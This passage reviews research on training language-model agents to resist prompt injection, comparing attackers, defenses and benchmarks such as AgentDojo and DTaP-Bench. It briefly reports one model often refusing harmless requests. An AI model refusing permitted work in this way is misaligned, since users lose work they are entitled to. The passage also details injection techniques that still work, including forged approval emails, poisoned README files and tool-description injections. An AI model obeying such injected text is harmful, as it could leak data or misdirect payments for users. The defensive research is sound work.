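PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defense in three of the four settings, the exception being supervised training on Qwen3-4B. But the only large gap, 19 cases against 11, is about 1.9 standard errors when the two results are treated as independent samples, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Both models faced the same 40 cases, so a case-by-case comparison would be more precise, but He and colleagues report only totals. They also chose cases in which a fixed attack had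 already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the attack success rates are higher than they would be on AgentDojo as a whole.

The Llama results add little evidence because the two Llama collections were nearly the same size (1,783 injections from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer). That leaves Qwen3-4B, where the two retraining methods gave opposite results. The experiment therefore supports He and colleagues' cautious conclusion that a more successful attacker doesn't guarantee a better defense, but it doesn't show that the extra attacks did harm.

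### Counting techniques

He et al. suspect that RL-Hammer and PISmith both find a few methods that work and then repeat them. Both tools reward variety, but only in the text. RL-Hammer can compare the wording or embeddings of its injections, and PISmith encourages randomness in the choice of tokens. An attacker can satisfy either by changing the capitalization or adding irrelevant sentences. Such rewording produces more attacks without increasing technique coverage, the number of distinct ways in which the attacks get a model to obey.

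The best evidence that automated attackers converge in this way comes from *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026). It classifies the injections with which several attackers succeeded against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo. It uses a taxonomy of six classes and 34 techniques based on how the text is built, such as claiming authority, imitating an error message or switching languages. Of these attackers, Climbing the Hill is trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets, and PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance. AutoPI, the paper's own attacker, needs no training. It can either keep rewriting AgentDojo's standard message or write an injection for every entry in the taxonomy and then rework the failures.

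| Attacker | Cases broken | Techniques used successfully |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one message | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| AutoPI, working through the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

The success rates compare the attackers at equal or lower compute, while the technique counts for Climbing the Hill and PIMiner come from longer runs. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks included a claim of authority, and 95% included a claim that the agent was obliged to act. PIMiner's three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successful attacks. A developer who trained on Climbing the Hill's output would have thousands of examples of much the same argument.

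AutoPI covers more techniques partly because it writes its attacks from the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use to count them. Its lead shrinks in a fairer comparison with 98 successes from each attacker, where AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI's two modes are easier to compare because they share a language model and can have the same budget. With 529 attempts per case, rewriting one message broke 67.0% of cases and covered 20 techniques, while working through the taxonomy broke 42.9% and covered 31. An attacker that aims only for success therefore has a reason to use fewer techniques.

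Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defense on any of these attacks, but they cite two results that link coverage to robustness. In the RETA study, adding training attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen attack family from 25.7% to 30.7%. In a jailbreak study that kept the training set the same size, models resisted unseen attacks better when the training attacks covered more techniques.

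### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE's attacker, like RETA's, earns a reward for injections that a dictionary of 32 known techniques doesn't explain. To build the dictionary, an embedding model turns descriptions of the successful injections, without details such as names and account numbers, into vectors. The program then looks for 32 shared components that can rebuild them:

`minimize over D and C:  ½ · ‖X − D·C‖² + α · (sum of absolute values in C)`

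X contains the description vectors, D the 32 components, and C the amount of each component in each description. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the descriptions. The second pushes most entries in C to zero, so each description uses only a few components. One of the resulting components covers injections in which the attacker pretends the current task is finished and then resets the agent's instructions.

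A judge model scores each new injection from 0 to 1 for how fully the dictionary explains it, and a lower score earns a higher reward. The attacker receives the reward only when the injection works, so text that is new but ineffective earns nothing. The program keeps the old entries whenever it rebuilds the dictionary, so a technique repeated from earlier in the run isn't rewarded as new.

He and colleagues used the same score to look for repetition in the other tools. At each stage of an attacker's training, they built a dictionary from all its successes so far and measured how well that dictionary explained ChatInject's unseen injections. On Qwen3-4B, the score leveled off near 0.20 for RL-Hammer and reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell after the first two stages. They suggest that repeated techniques crowd out the rest. But a growing collection of successes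 can't lose techniques, so a falling score must partly reflect how the dictionary is fitted. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked the judge's scores against human labels.

The last column of the first table gives more direct evidence, with models retrained on PIPETTE's attacks doing best in all four settings, usually by several cases. However, PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, with 8,299 injections on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result, since the much larger increase in size from RL-Hammer's collection to PISmith's brought no consistent gain. A firmer test would cut the collections to equal size or run PIPETTE's attacker without the coverage reward, but He and colleagues report neither.

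### A check before each action

Like RETA's model, PIPETTE's defended model writes out two checks before it calls a tool, one for attempts to redirect it and one for whether the planned calls fit the user's request. PIPETTE's second check is looser and requires only that each call serve a goal the user authorized. Tool outputs can supply details for that goal but can't add a new one, so an agent asked to pay a bill can take the account number from a file. This rule doesn't protect the user if an attacker has changed the number, because paying the bill is still the authorized goal.

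Training also has to tell the model where a run went wrong. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up on the user's task gets the same score of zero as one that obeys the attacker. PIPETTE therefore adds a score for each token. During training the developer knows the injected text, and can have the model reread its own output twice, once after a note to ignore the injection and once after a note to follow it:

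`token score = log [ P(token | note to ignore) / P(token | note to follow) ]`

If the agent starts typing an outsider's address into an email, those tokens lower the reward because they are more likely after the note telling the agent to follow the injection. Tokens that serve the user's task tend to raise the reward. The deployed model runs without either note.

He and colleagues added these parts one at a time on Qwen3-4B and tested each version with ChatInject on 420 AgentDojo cases.

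| Training | ChatInject success | User tasks completed, attacked | User tasks completed, clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Outcome reward only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With written checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With checks and token scores | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

Training on the collected attacks with a plain outcome reward provided nearly all the security against this template. The written checks mainly helped the agent finish the user's task when an injection was present.

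### PIPETTE under static and adaptive attack

Static attacks now succeed too rarely to tell the better defenses apart. Averaged over five attack templates on AgentDojo, the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B was 13.5% without a defense, 0.81% with Meta-SecAlign and 0.43% with PIPETTE. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, it was 0.48% with PIPETTE and 0.52% with SecOPD, which trains a model to act on an injected input as it would on the clean one. With PIPETTE, the average success rate also stayed below 2% on Agent Security Bench, a second unseen benchmark.

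The two searches show the differences between the defenses more clearly. The table gives the share of the 40 selected cases that each search broke within about 250 attempts.

| Model | Defense | TAP | Genetic search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
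| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's original training | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

We can learn little from the Llama figures, because the genetic search broke only seven of the 40 cases even without a defense. On GPT-OSS-20B, the same search broke 37 cases before PIPETTE's training and four afterwards, which is the strongest result in the paper. With only 40 cases, though, the attack's true success rate after training could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%.

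The search was modest. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote the injections, whereas Nasr et al. used Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 800 attempts. Neither search was given information about how PIPETTE works, so both could adapt only by observing the agent's behavior. PIPETTE's attacker also trained only against the undefended model. He et al. point out that a single pass like this can't reveal weaknesses that first appear in the hardened model.

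The test environments were only partly new. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, and the two share tools for email, calendars, banking and files. The tasks don't overlap, but some of the attacker's goals, such as transferring money to an outside account, are similar.

PIPETTE mostly preserves utility. The share of clean AgentDojo tasks completed changed by about one point on three of the four models and rose by three points on Qwen3-4B. Llama completed 41.2% of these tasks with PIPETTE and 29.9% with Meta-SecAlign. The clearest loss was on Qwen3.6-27B under attack, where the share of user tasks completed fell from 97.5% to 87.5% with TAP and to 90.0% with the genetic search. The written checks add less than half a second to an average Slack task on Qwen3-4B, far less than RETA's checks added.

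### Generating whole environments

PIPETTE varies the attack technique but draws all its training tasks from one benchmark. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies the environment instead. From a short example task, a language model infers what kind of software the task needs, such as a hotel booking system, and writes a working program with its own data, rules and tools. Other models test the program and write user tasks for it. Generating one environment costs about $0.59.

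ToolHazard also finds places to put the injection. It lists the fields that can hold free text, such as comments, and works out which tools write to and read from each one. It then runs an agent on the clean task and keeps the fields the agent reads. Each attack pairs a goal suited to the environment with one of six fixed templates. Mou and colleagues ended up with 60 environments for training and 28 for testing.

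They first fine-tuned the model on successful runs in clean environments, then used reinforcement learning in environments that contained attacks. The reward was the score for the user's task minus the score for the attacker's, so an agent that did nothing would earn zero. To test whether the training transferred between attack techniques, they trained Qwen3-8B on three of the templates and attacked it with the other three. Their attack success rate gives partial credit when the agent carries out part of the attacker's task.

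| Training of Qwen3-8B | ASR, three held-out templates | User tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.19% | 65.57% |
| Clean environments only | 28.75% | 71.98% |
| Three other templates | 26.92% | 73.31% |
| All six templates | 25.45% | 74.59% |

Training on three templates did almost as well as training on all six, so Mou and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers to unseen attack strategies. But training in clean environments had already lowered the rate to 28.75%, so the three training attacks account for less than two points of the ten-point drop. Adding the test templates to training removed only another point and a half. Because direct practice on an attack helped so little, the experiment provides little evidence about transfer. The reinforcement-learning stage was also short, at no more than 50 steps on 329 examples.

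Two of the three held-out templates resemble a training template, a message that claims to come from the user and asks the agent to do something else first. Both open with nearly the same request, then add a ready-made tool call or a fake conversation.

It's also unclear whether the environments in this test were new, because Mou and colleagues don't say which ones they used for the held-out templates. They describe the 60 training environments and 28 test environments as disjoint, although a product review system with the same name appears in both lists. In their main evaluation, the same three templates had an average success rate of 52% on the untrained Qwen3-8B, compared with 37.19% here, so something about the setup was different.

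The results on AgentDojo, which other researchers built, are better evidence for transfer to new environments. Clean training left the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B at 27.1%, close to the original 29.2%, and training with attacks lowered it to 18.3%. Against Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 14.2% to 7.2%. Familiar wording may have helped here too, because the training message that claims to come from the user closely follows AgentDojo's standard attack.

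### Harder examples close to the right answer

A training set can also cover too narrow a range of attacker goals. Gong, Wang and Liu (2026) argue in *LOCALALIGN* that Meta-SecAlign's examples are too easy because the answer to the injected instruction is very different from the answer to the user's. In one example, the user asks whether a forecast means sunny weather, to be answered only "True" or "False", and the injection asks for a multiplication whose result is 98. A real attacker might instead want a shopping assistant to recommend a different product from the same list.

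LocalAlign starts with a model already trained with Meta-SecAlign. For each sample, a language model writes an injection that asks a related question about the same data, whose answer is close to the correct one but wrong. In the weather example, the injection asks whether the forecast suggests rain, and the answer is "False". The defended model learns to prefer the correct answer, and training gives more weight to examples where the two answers are closer.

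Gong and colleagues chose this method partly because it takes little compute. They estimate that optimizing the training injections with GCG would take 31,928 GPU-hours, compared with 2.5 hours on two GPUs for ordinary fine-tuning. Writing a LocalAlign injection takes one call to a language model. The evidence for the underlying idea is weak, though. Across 6,133 samples, the model was more likely to produce the attacker's answer when that answer was closer to the correct one, but the correlation was only −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

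The improvement on held-out data was much larger. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers that was not in the training data, hand-written attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 7.0% against LocalAlign. When Gong and colleagues adapted the attacks to the defense, the rates were 56.0% and 9.0%. On InjecAgent, the success rate fell to zero. Across five utility benchmarks, LocalAlign's largest drop relative to Meta-SecAlign was under 2%.

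LocalAlign also resisted GCG better than StruQ or Meta-SecAlign did, although it had never trained on optimized text. This suggests that harder goals can improve resistance to new wording as well. But Gong and colleagues tested only hand-written injections, GCG and adapted versions of both. They did not test a language-model search or a reinforcement-learning attacker, the methods that broke Meta-SecAlign most thoroughly without access to its weights.

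## SecPO: training on attacks optimized against the current model

Nasr and colleagues recommended optimizing attacks inside the training loop, but their evidence came from image classifiers. In October 2026, Chen, Peng and colleagues tested this advice on Meta-SecAlign's training recipe. They kept its 19,157 instruction-following samples, its separate role for untrusted data and its pairs of desirable and undesirable answers, but made two changes. They added a search before each update that rewrote the training injections to be as effective as possible against the current model. They also replaced direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss used in SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, with a new loss called SecPO (secure preference optimization).

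### Why DPO preserves some of the weakness

DPO compares the model in training with a reference, which in Meta-SecAlign is the undefended model reading the same attacked input. Under certain assumptions, minimizing the DPO loss is equivalent to maximizing this objective:

`average over attacked inputs x of [ expected reward of the model's answer − β · KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_undef(·|x) ) ]`

π_θ is the model in training and π_undef is the undefended model. The reward is higher for secure answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the undefended model's. Penalizing that distance makes sense in ordinary fine-tuning, where the starting model is mostly good and shouldn't change much. But an undefended model obeys injections, so here the penalty pulls the trained model back toward obeying them.

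The best possible model under this objective has a known form, which shows how strong the pull is:

`π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = [ π_undef(y_w|x) / π_undef(y_l|x) ] · exp( (r_w − r_l) / β )`

Here y_w and y_l are the desirable and undesirable answers, and r_w and r_l are their rewards. Suppose an injection makes the undefended model 1,000 times as likely to give the attacker's answer as the right one. The reward then has to offset those odds before the trained model is equally likely to give either answer. A more effective injection makes the odds worse, so the flaw in DPO matters more as the training attacks improve.

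### A reference that ignores injections

Chen, Peng and colleagues asked what the ideal reference would be. They describe an "oracle" model that injections don't affect and that otherwise behaves exactly like the undefended model:

`π_oracle(·|x_inj) = π_oracle(·|x_clean) = π_undef(·|x_clean)`

The equality on the left is the security requirement, and the one on the right is the utility requirement. No such oracle exists, but training doesn't need one. The training program made each attacked input x_inj by adding an injection to a clean input x_clean, so it can get the oracle's probabilities by giving the clean input to the undefended model. Putting these into DPO gives the SecPO loss:

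`L = −log σ( β · log[ π_θ(y_w|x_inj) / π_undef(y_w|x_clean) ] − β · log[ π_θ(y_l|x_inj) / π_undef(y_l|x_clean) ] )`

If the undefended model assigns the right answer 1,000 times the probability of the wrong one on the clean input, the trained model now starts with that advantage.

For any one sample, the two losses push the weights in the same direction and differ only in how hard they push. The push is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the quantity inside σ in the loss. SecPO's m is lower than DPO's by β · Δ, where:

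`Δ = log[ π_undef(y_l|x_inj) / π_undef(y_w|x_inj) ] − log[ π_undef(y_l|x_clean) / π_undef(y_w|x_clean) ]`

Δ measures how far the injection shifted the undefended model toward the attacker's answer. Suppose Δ is 40 and β is 0.1, the value used in training. At the start, when DPO's m is 0, SecPO's update on the sample is about twice as strong as DPO's. Once DPO's m reaches 4, DPO has almost stopped learning from the sample, and SecPO's update is about 28 times as strong. So SecPO keeps learning from the injections that most affected the undefended model, even after DPO has largely stopped.

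The measurements fit this account. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with Meta-SecAlign's simple injections, DPO lowered the average log probability of the undesirable answers to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700. The SecPO model's weights moved only slightly farther from their starting point (a distance of 1.33, compared with 1.19 for DPO).

The theory behind the loss assumes that the preference labels come from a random process in which the better answer usually wins but sometimes loses. In the training data the secure answer always wins, and Chen, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that such data meet the assumption. The theoretical support is therefore weaker than the derivation suggests, and the case for SecPO depends on the experiments.

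### Attacking the model before every update

The training attacks come from PAIR, a search method in which one language model writes injections and another judges how well they worked. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each update uses 256 samples. The program first attacks the current model on each of them:

1. Eight separate searches start from different templates, such as a claim of authority, a correction to the task or a role play. Each template contains the injected task.
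2. The model in training responds to all eight injections. A judge scores each response from 1 to 10 for progress toward the injected task, and explains how the next attempt could do better.
3. The attacker model reads the recent attempts, responses and feedback, and rewrites each injection.
4. After 30 rounds, the program takes the highest-scoring of the 240 injections and trains on it, even if it failed.

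One pass through the data takes about 75 updates and 4.6 million responses from the model being trained. The run took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. The attacker and judge were small commercial Gemini models, which can handle many requests in parallel.

Chen, Peng and colleagues rejected other kinds of training attack because they judged that these would take too much compute. A reinforcement-learning attacker would have to be trained alongside the defender. The fastest gradient-based methods take about one GPU-minute per sample, or about 320 GPU-hours for the whole dataset. The SecPO run itself used 288 GPU-hours, so by this estimate a comparison with gradient-based training attacks was feasible.

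The researchers did try training with a kind of gradient attack that takes less compute. It makes small adjustments to ten vectors inserted directly into the model's input, instead of searching for words. When this was used with DPO, hand-written injections succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on Meta-SecAlign's fixed templates. It could also damage the model, and in one version accuracy on the MMLU-Pro exam questions fell to 25.9%, from 46.7% with the fixed templates.

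With the SecPO loss, PAIR rarely found an effective injection after about the 30th update, so the model trained mostly on failed attacks for more than half of the run. A stronger search might have kept finding weaknesses to train on.

### Results against searches absent from training

The main tests ran three attacks on 1,024 samples from SEP, the benchmark in which every sample has its own injected task. Two were searches with up to 800 attempts per sample: the genetic search from Nasr and colleagues' study, and TAP, which explores a tree of rewritten injections and prunes the weak branches. The third, PISmith, trained a new reinforcement-learning attacker against each model and then had ten attempts per sample. The table gives the share of samples in which at least one attempt succeeded. The static rows give this share for six hand-written templates on the full benchmark.

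| Model and attack | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | Optimized attacks, DPO | Optimized attacks, SecPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, static | 98.1% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic | 100% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP | 100% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, static | 98.9% | 2.9% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
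| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

The Llama rows provide the comparison missing from Nasr and colleagues' work. The Meta-SecAlign column and the next one use the same model, samples and loss, and differ only in the injections. The genetic search's success rate falls from 89.1% to 29.2% between them, so the fixed training attacks were a large part of why Meta-SecAlign failed. Changing the loss as well lowers the rate to 12.3%. With 1,024 samples, these differences are far too large to be chance.

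With DPO, however, switching to optimized attacks in training made both models slightly more vulnerable to static attacks, which use hand-written templates. A developer who looked only at the static results would have kept Meta-SecAlign and rejected a much stronger defense.

Chen, Peng and colleagues replaced a fixed template with injections that a language model wrote and then revised over 30 rounds, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the repeated revision and how much from more natural and varied text. Training another model on the language model's first drafts would have helped separate the two. They also didn't run these attacks against a model trained with the SecPO loss on fixed injections, so it's unclear whether the loss would help as much without the optimized attacks.

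The PISmith figures probably overstate the defense's robustness. An attacker trained against a robust model has few successes to learn from. Each attacker had about 15,000 attempts, and *AutoDojo* found that longer training made PISmith considerably stronger.

The training improved security with little change in utility. Llama's average score on six benchmarks of instruction following, science and mathematics rose from 46.9% to 47.5%, and Qwen's rose from 88.9% to 89.1%.

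### Reusing the attacks on a larger model

Chen, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on a fixed set of injections that the search had found against Llama, paired with Qwen's own desirable and undesirable answers. They never ran the search against Qwen during its training, which took seven hours on eight H200s.

In terms of the min-max objective, this is training on a fixed set Q. Nasr and colleagues expected such training to fail, but the genetic search succeeded about as rarely against Qwen as against Llama, which had trained on attacks against itself. Good enough fixed attacks can evidently produce considerable robustness, as the RETA and PIPETTE results also suggested. The saved set may be particularly useful because it includes injections written against Llama at every stage of its training, from undefended to robust.

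Training on reused attacks may still protect a model less well than training on live ones. With DPO, the genetic search succeeded in 60.9% of cases on Qwen and 29.2% on Llama. But the models differ in many ways, and no experiment trained the same model on both live and reused attacks.

The saved injections also helped a different training method. SecOPD, which some of the same researchers developed, trains a model on its own responses to attacked inputs. Replacing SecOPD's original injections with the saved ones, and changing nothing else, cut the genetic search's success rate on SEP from 86.7% to 34.4%.

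### From text questions to agents

The training samples contain no tools or multi-step tasks, so Chen, Peng and colleagues tested whether the robustness carried over to agents. They evaluated the Qwen model on AgentDojo, AgentDyn and DTaP-Bench, which has much stronger fixed attacks than the other two.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. An automated attacker puts injections in emails and documents, in the descriptions of the agent's tools, or in "skills", packaged instructions that an agent can load. One attack on a sales database, for example, forges an email thread in which the user seems to have approved sending out confidential data. The attacker revises failed injections using feedback from a stand-in agent, and human reviewers check the results. The benchmark then replays these attacks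 unchanged, so they are optimized against the stand-in agent but not adapted to the model under test.

The table compares the agents on all three benchmarks. The DTaP-Bench figures cover 1,838 indirect injections. The last two columns show results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

| Test | Undefended Qwen | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
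| AgentDojo, fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, genetic search (ASR@800) | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% | 11.3% | not tested |
| AgentDyn, fixed attack | 22.0% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DTaP-Bench | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% | 20.8% | 2.2% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| AgentDyn tasks completed, no attack | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% |
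| DTaP-Bench tasks completed, under attack | 65.8% | 70.0% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 58.2% |

On AgentDojo, the genetic search used the same 80 cases and the same attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Nasr and colleagues' study. It succeeded in 65 cases against the undefended model, 63 against Meta-SecAlign and 7 against SecPO. With so few cases, the true success rate against SecPO could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 17%, still far below the 79% against Meta-SecAlign. In all the AgentDojo and AgentDyn tests of the Qwen models, the software also repeated the user's request after each tool output, a defense called sandwiching, so these figures reflect the combined effect of training and sandwiching.

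AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to data, so they test whether the model can still act on what it reads. In one task, the user asks the agent to check the rating of the shoes bought that day and, if it is below 4.0, replace them for no more than $100. The SecPO model found a rating of 3.2 in the shop's records, searched for alternatives and bought a better-rated pair for $80.49. It completed 43 of the 60 tasks, the same number as the undefended model.

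DTaP-Bench also helps show how a defense copes with injections that resemble the user's own task, which the RETA experiments left open. Chen, Peng and colleagues picked out 481 cases in which the injection tries to change a value, conclusion or action central to the task, as in the wrong-diagnosis example. These injections succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign. Based on the totals, the other injections succeeded against SecPO about 6% of the time. SecPO is therefore still about twice as vulnerable to injections that resemble the task, though it is much less vulnerable to them than Meta-SecAlign.

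When several injections appeared in one task, SecPO followed the attacker's instructions in 4 of 123 cases, compared with 41 for Meta-SecAlign. In one case, the user asked for a refund on a single damaged item. Meta-SecAlign refunded ten orders belonging to other customers, while SecPO refunded only the damaged item.

Most surprisingly, SecPO's protection transferred to images, even though the training used only text. Repeat-After-Me, an attack Chen and other researchers had published earlier, writes instructions on top of an image and revises them after each failure. With up to 1,600 attempts per case, it got Meta-SecAlign to leak private information in 100% of cases and to call a malicious tool in 77%. The SecPO-trained model did neither in any case. Its accuracy on questions about ordinary document images fell from 96.0% before training to 95.2% after.

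### The attacks that still work

Chen, Peng and colleagues reviewed the 7 successful attacks on AgentDojo and the 140 on DTaP-Bench. Many presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, the user asked the agent to repair a Python installation. The project's README file said that the tests would pass only if the agent also created a helper file using MD5, an outdated and insecure hash function. The agent repaired the installation and created the file. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the result might not notice anything wrong.

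They expect later attacks to contain no instructions. For example, a false bug report could convince an agent that it needs a package the attacker controls. Training a model to ignore injected instructions doesn't directly address this, because the agent is acting on a false claim and may need to trust similar claims to do its job.

Successful attacks also took more attempts and cost more. In the AgentDojo cases that the genetic search broke, it needed an average of 109 attempts and $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign, and 227 attempts and $34.90 against SecPO. The medians rose from 53 to 96 attempts and from $2.56 to $13.20. These figures exclude failed searches, and the SecPO averages come from only seven cases, presumably among the easiest to break. Including the failures would probably make the increase larger.

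Chen, Peng and colleagues released a version of the attack that uses cheaper language models and can make 800 attempts on all 80 cases for less than $200. It may work less often than the more expensive version, which produced the success rates above. But someone hoping to redirect a payment could easily afford either version.

### Comparing SecPO with GPT-5.5 and Claude

Chen, Peng and colleagues write that their model is as secure as GPT-5.5. The results of AgentDojo's genetic search support this, with 7 broken cases against 9. The larger gap on DTaP-Bench is harder to interpret because the two models ran in different agent software. The software for the Qwen models labeled everything an attacker could have changed as untrusted, including, in the published examples, instructions that the attacker appended to tool descriptions. Agent software usually presents tool descriptions alongside the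 developer's instructions, and Chen, Liu and colleagues found that injections in tool descriptions and skills worked more often than those in emails and documents. The labels may therefore account for some of SecPO's advantage over GPT-5.5, but they can't explain its advantage over Meta-SecAlign, which uses the same format.

Claude Opus 5 resisted the DTaP-Bench attacks best but completed the fewest user tasks under attack, 58.2% compared with SecPO's 74.5%. Chen, Peng and colleagues also point to AgentDyn, where Claude completed 70.0% of tasks without any attack and often refused harmless requests. Claude and SecPO differed there by one task out of 60, though GPT-5.5 completed eight more than Claude. The comparison didn't test Claude against the genetic search, so it doesn't show whether Claude or SecPO better resists an adaptive attacker.

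### How different were the tests from the training?

The genetic search and TAP come from the same attack family as PAIR, so testing on them mainly changed the algorithm and raised the number of attempts from 240 to 800. PISmith belongs to a different family, but its injections are still fluent text written by a language model, so they may resemble the training attacks more than the difference in method suggests.

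The gradient-based tests are the best check on whether the robustness extends beyond attacks written by language models, because gradient-based suffixes look nothing like PAIR's output. These tests covered only the Llama model. After training on optimized attacks, GCG succeeded in 8.7% of cases with DPO and 5.8% with SecPO. An attack that frames the injection with tokens close to the reserved delimiters succeeded in 9.7% of cases with DPO and 10.6% with SecPO, so the new loss made no clear difference there. The low GCG rates suggest that the robustness does extend beyond model-written attacks. However, GCG had also looked weak against SecAlign until ASTRA and Checkpoint-GCG found suffixes it had missed. Chen, Peng and colleagues released both the defended and undefended weights, so outsiders have everything they need to build the imitation checkpoints for Checkpoint-GCG.

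These experiments did not involve human attackers, who together broke every scenario in Nasr and colleagues' contest. The attacks that still work against SecPO rely on social engineering, which people may be good at adapting to a particular victim.

The main results also come from models that answer without reasoning first. Qwen3.6-27B can reason before answering, but Chen, Peng and colleagues turned this off in training and in the SecPO tests, and they leave SecPO for reasoning models to future work. The closest evidence is SecOPD, which they tested on DTaP-Bench with reasoning on. Its attack success rate fell from 48.4% to 15.5% with the saved injections, so the training attacks remain useful in that setting. That rate is still about twice SecPO's without reasoning, but the two methods also use different losses.

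SecPO's protection also depends on correct labels for untrusted text. Chen, Peng and colleagues trained for the goal of ignoring injected content, and they describe two harder goals. The first is to process an instruction as information, as when a user asks for a translation of an email full of commands. The second, which they consider unsolved, is to follow an instruction in the data only when it is consistent with the user's request.

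No other research group appears to have published an attack on SecPO's models. One of SecPO's creators, Chawin Sitawarin, also worked on Nasr and colleagues' study, which makes the reproduction of that study's genetic search somewhat more credible. But the same team built and evaluated the defense, and Meta-SecAlign also looked strong until other researchers attacked it.

### Training against an attacker that also learns

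PAIR starts again from its templates for every sample, and its attacker model never improves. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train the attacker and the defender together. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for a web agent with a method called ARLAS. The agent receives a task on a web page and some invented personal data, such as a password. At each step, the attacker adds text to the page. If the agent types any of the private data into the page, the attacker gains a point and the agent loses one. The agent gains a point only if it finishes the task without leaking the data.

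If an attacker and an agent train only against each other's latest version, they can repeat the same attacks and defenses, because the agent can forget how to resist an old attack while it learns to resist a new one. ARLAS therefore trains the agent against a version of the attacker chosen at random from all earlier ones, while the attacker always trains against the newest agent.

On new web tasks, the final attacker obtained private data from the original Gemma3 12B in 55% of runs and from the trained agent in about 35%. On Qwen3 14B, the attacker's success rate rose from 12% to 17% after training. ARLAS transferred weakly to AgentDojo, where attack success fell from 6.3% to 5.4% on Gemma and from 1.6% to 1.4% on Qwen. AgentDojo was not a sensitive test of the method, because these low starting rates left little room for improvement and the original Gemma model completed only 24.4% of the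 tasks.

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) obtained much larger gains with a more elaborate procedure. Their attacker can inject text several times during one task and revise it after seeing what the agent did. The attacker and the agent train together, each against current and earlier versions of the other. In a final stage, the trained attackers target two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the agent learns to imitate 5,760 runs in which those models resisted the attack and completed the task.

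The table shows how each stage changed Qwen3.5-9B. In the first two result columns, a fixed attacker model adapts its injections during each task. In AgentLAB, an outside benchmark, GPT-5.4 wrote the adaptive attacks.

| Training | Attack success | Tasks completed safely | Attack success on AgentLAB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% | 37.4% |
| Fixed templates only | 31.0% | 46.7% | not reported |
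| Joint training | 25.8% | 54.8% | 15.8% |
| Joint training, then demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% | 14.1% |

Joint training alone did only about five points better than reinforcement learning on fixed templates. The demonstrations produced most of the gain, but they worked best combined with joint training. When Zhang and colleagues gave the demonstrations to an agent that had skipped joint training, the attack success rate was 6.0%. When they kept joint training but collected the demonstrations under fixed attacks, it was 9.0%.

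Zhang and colleagues also tried to break the finished agent. Four attackers from earlier in the training, with two attempts each, succeeded in 5.0% of cases. Another attacker continued to train against the finished agent, but its success rate never rose above 0.6%. All of these attackers share the agent's base model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers built on other models might find weaknesses that theirs missed.

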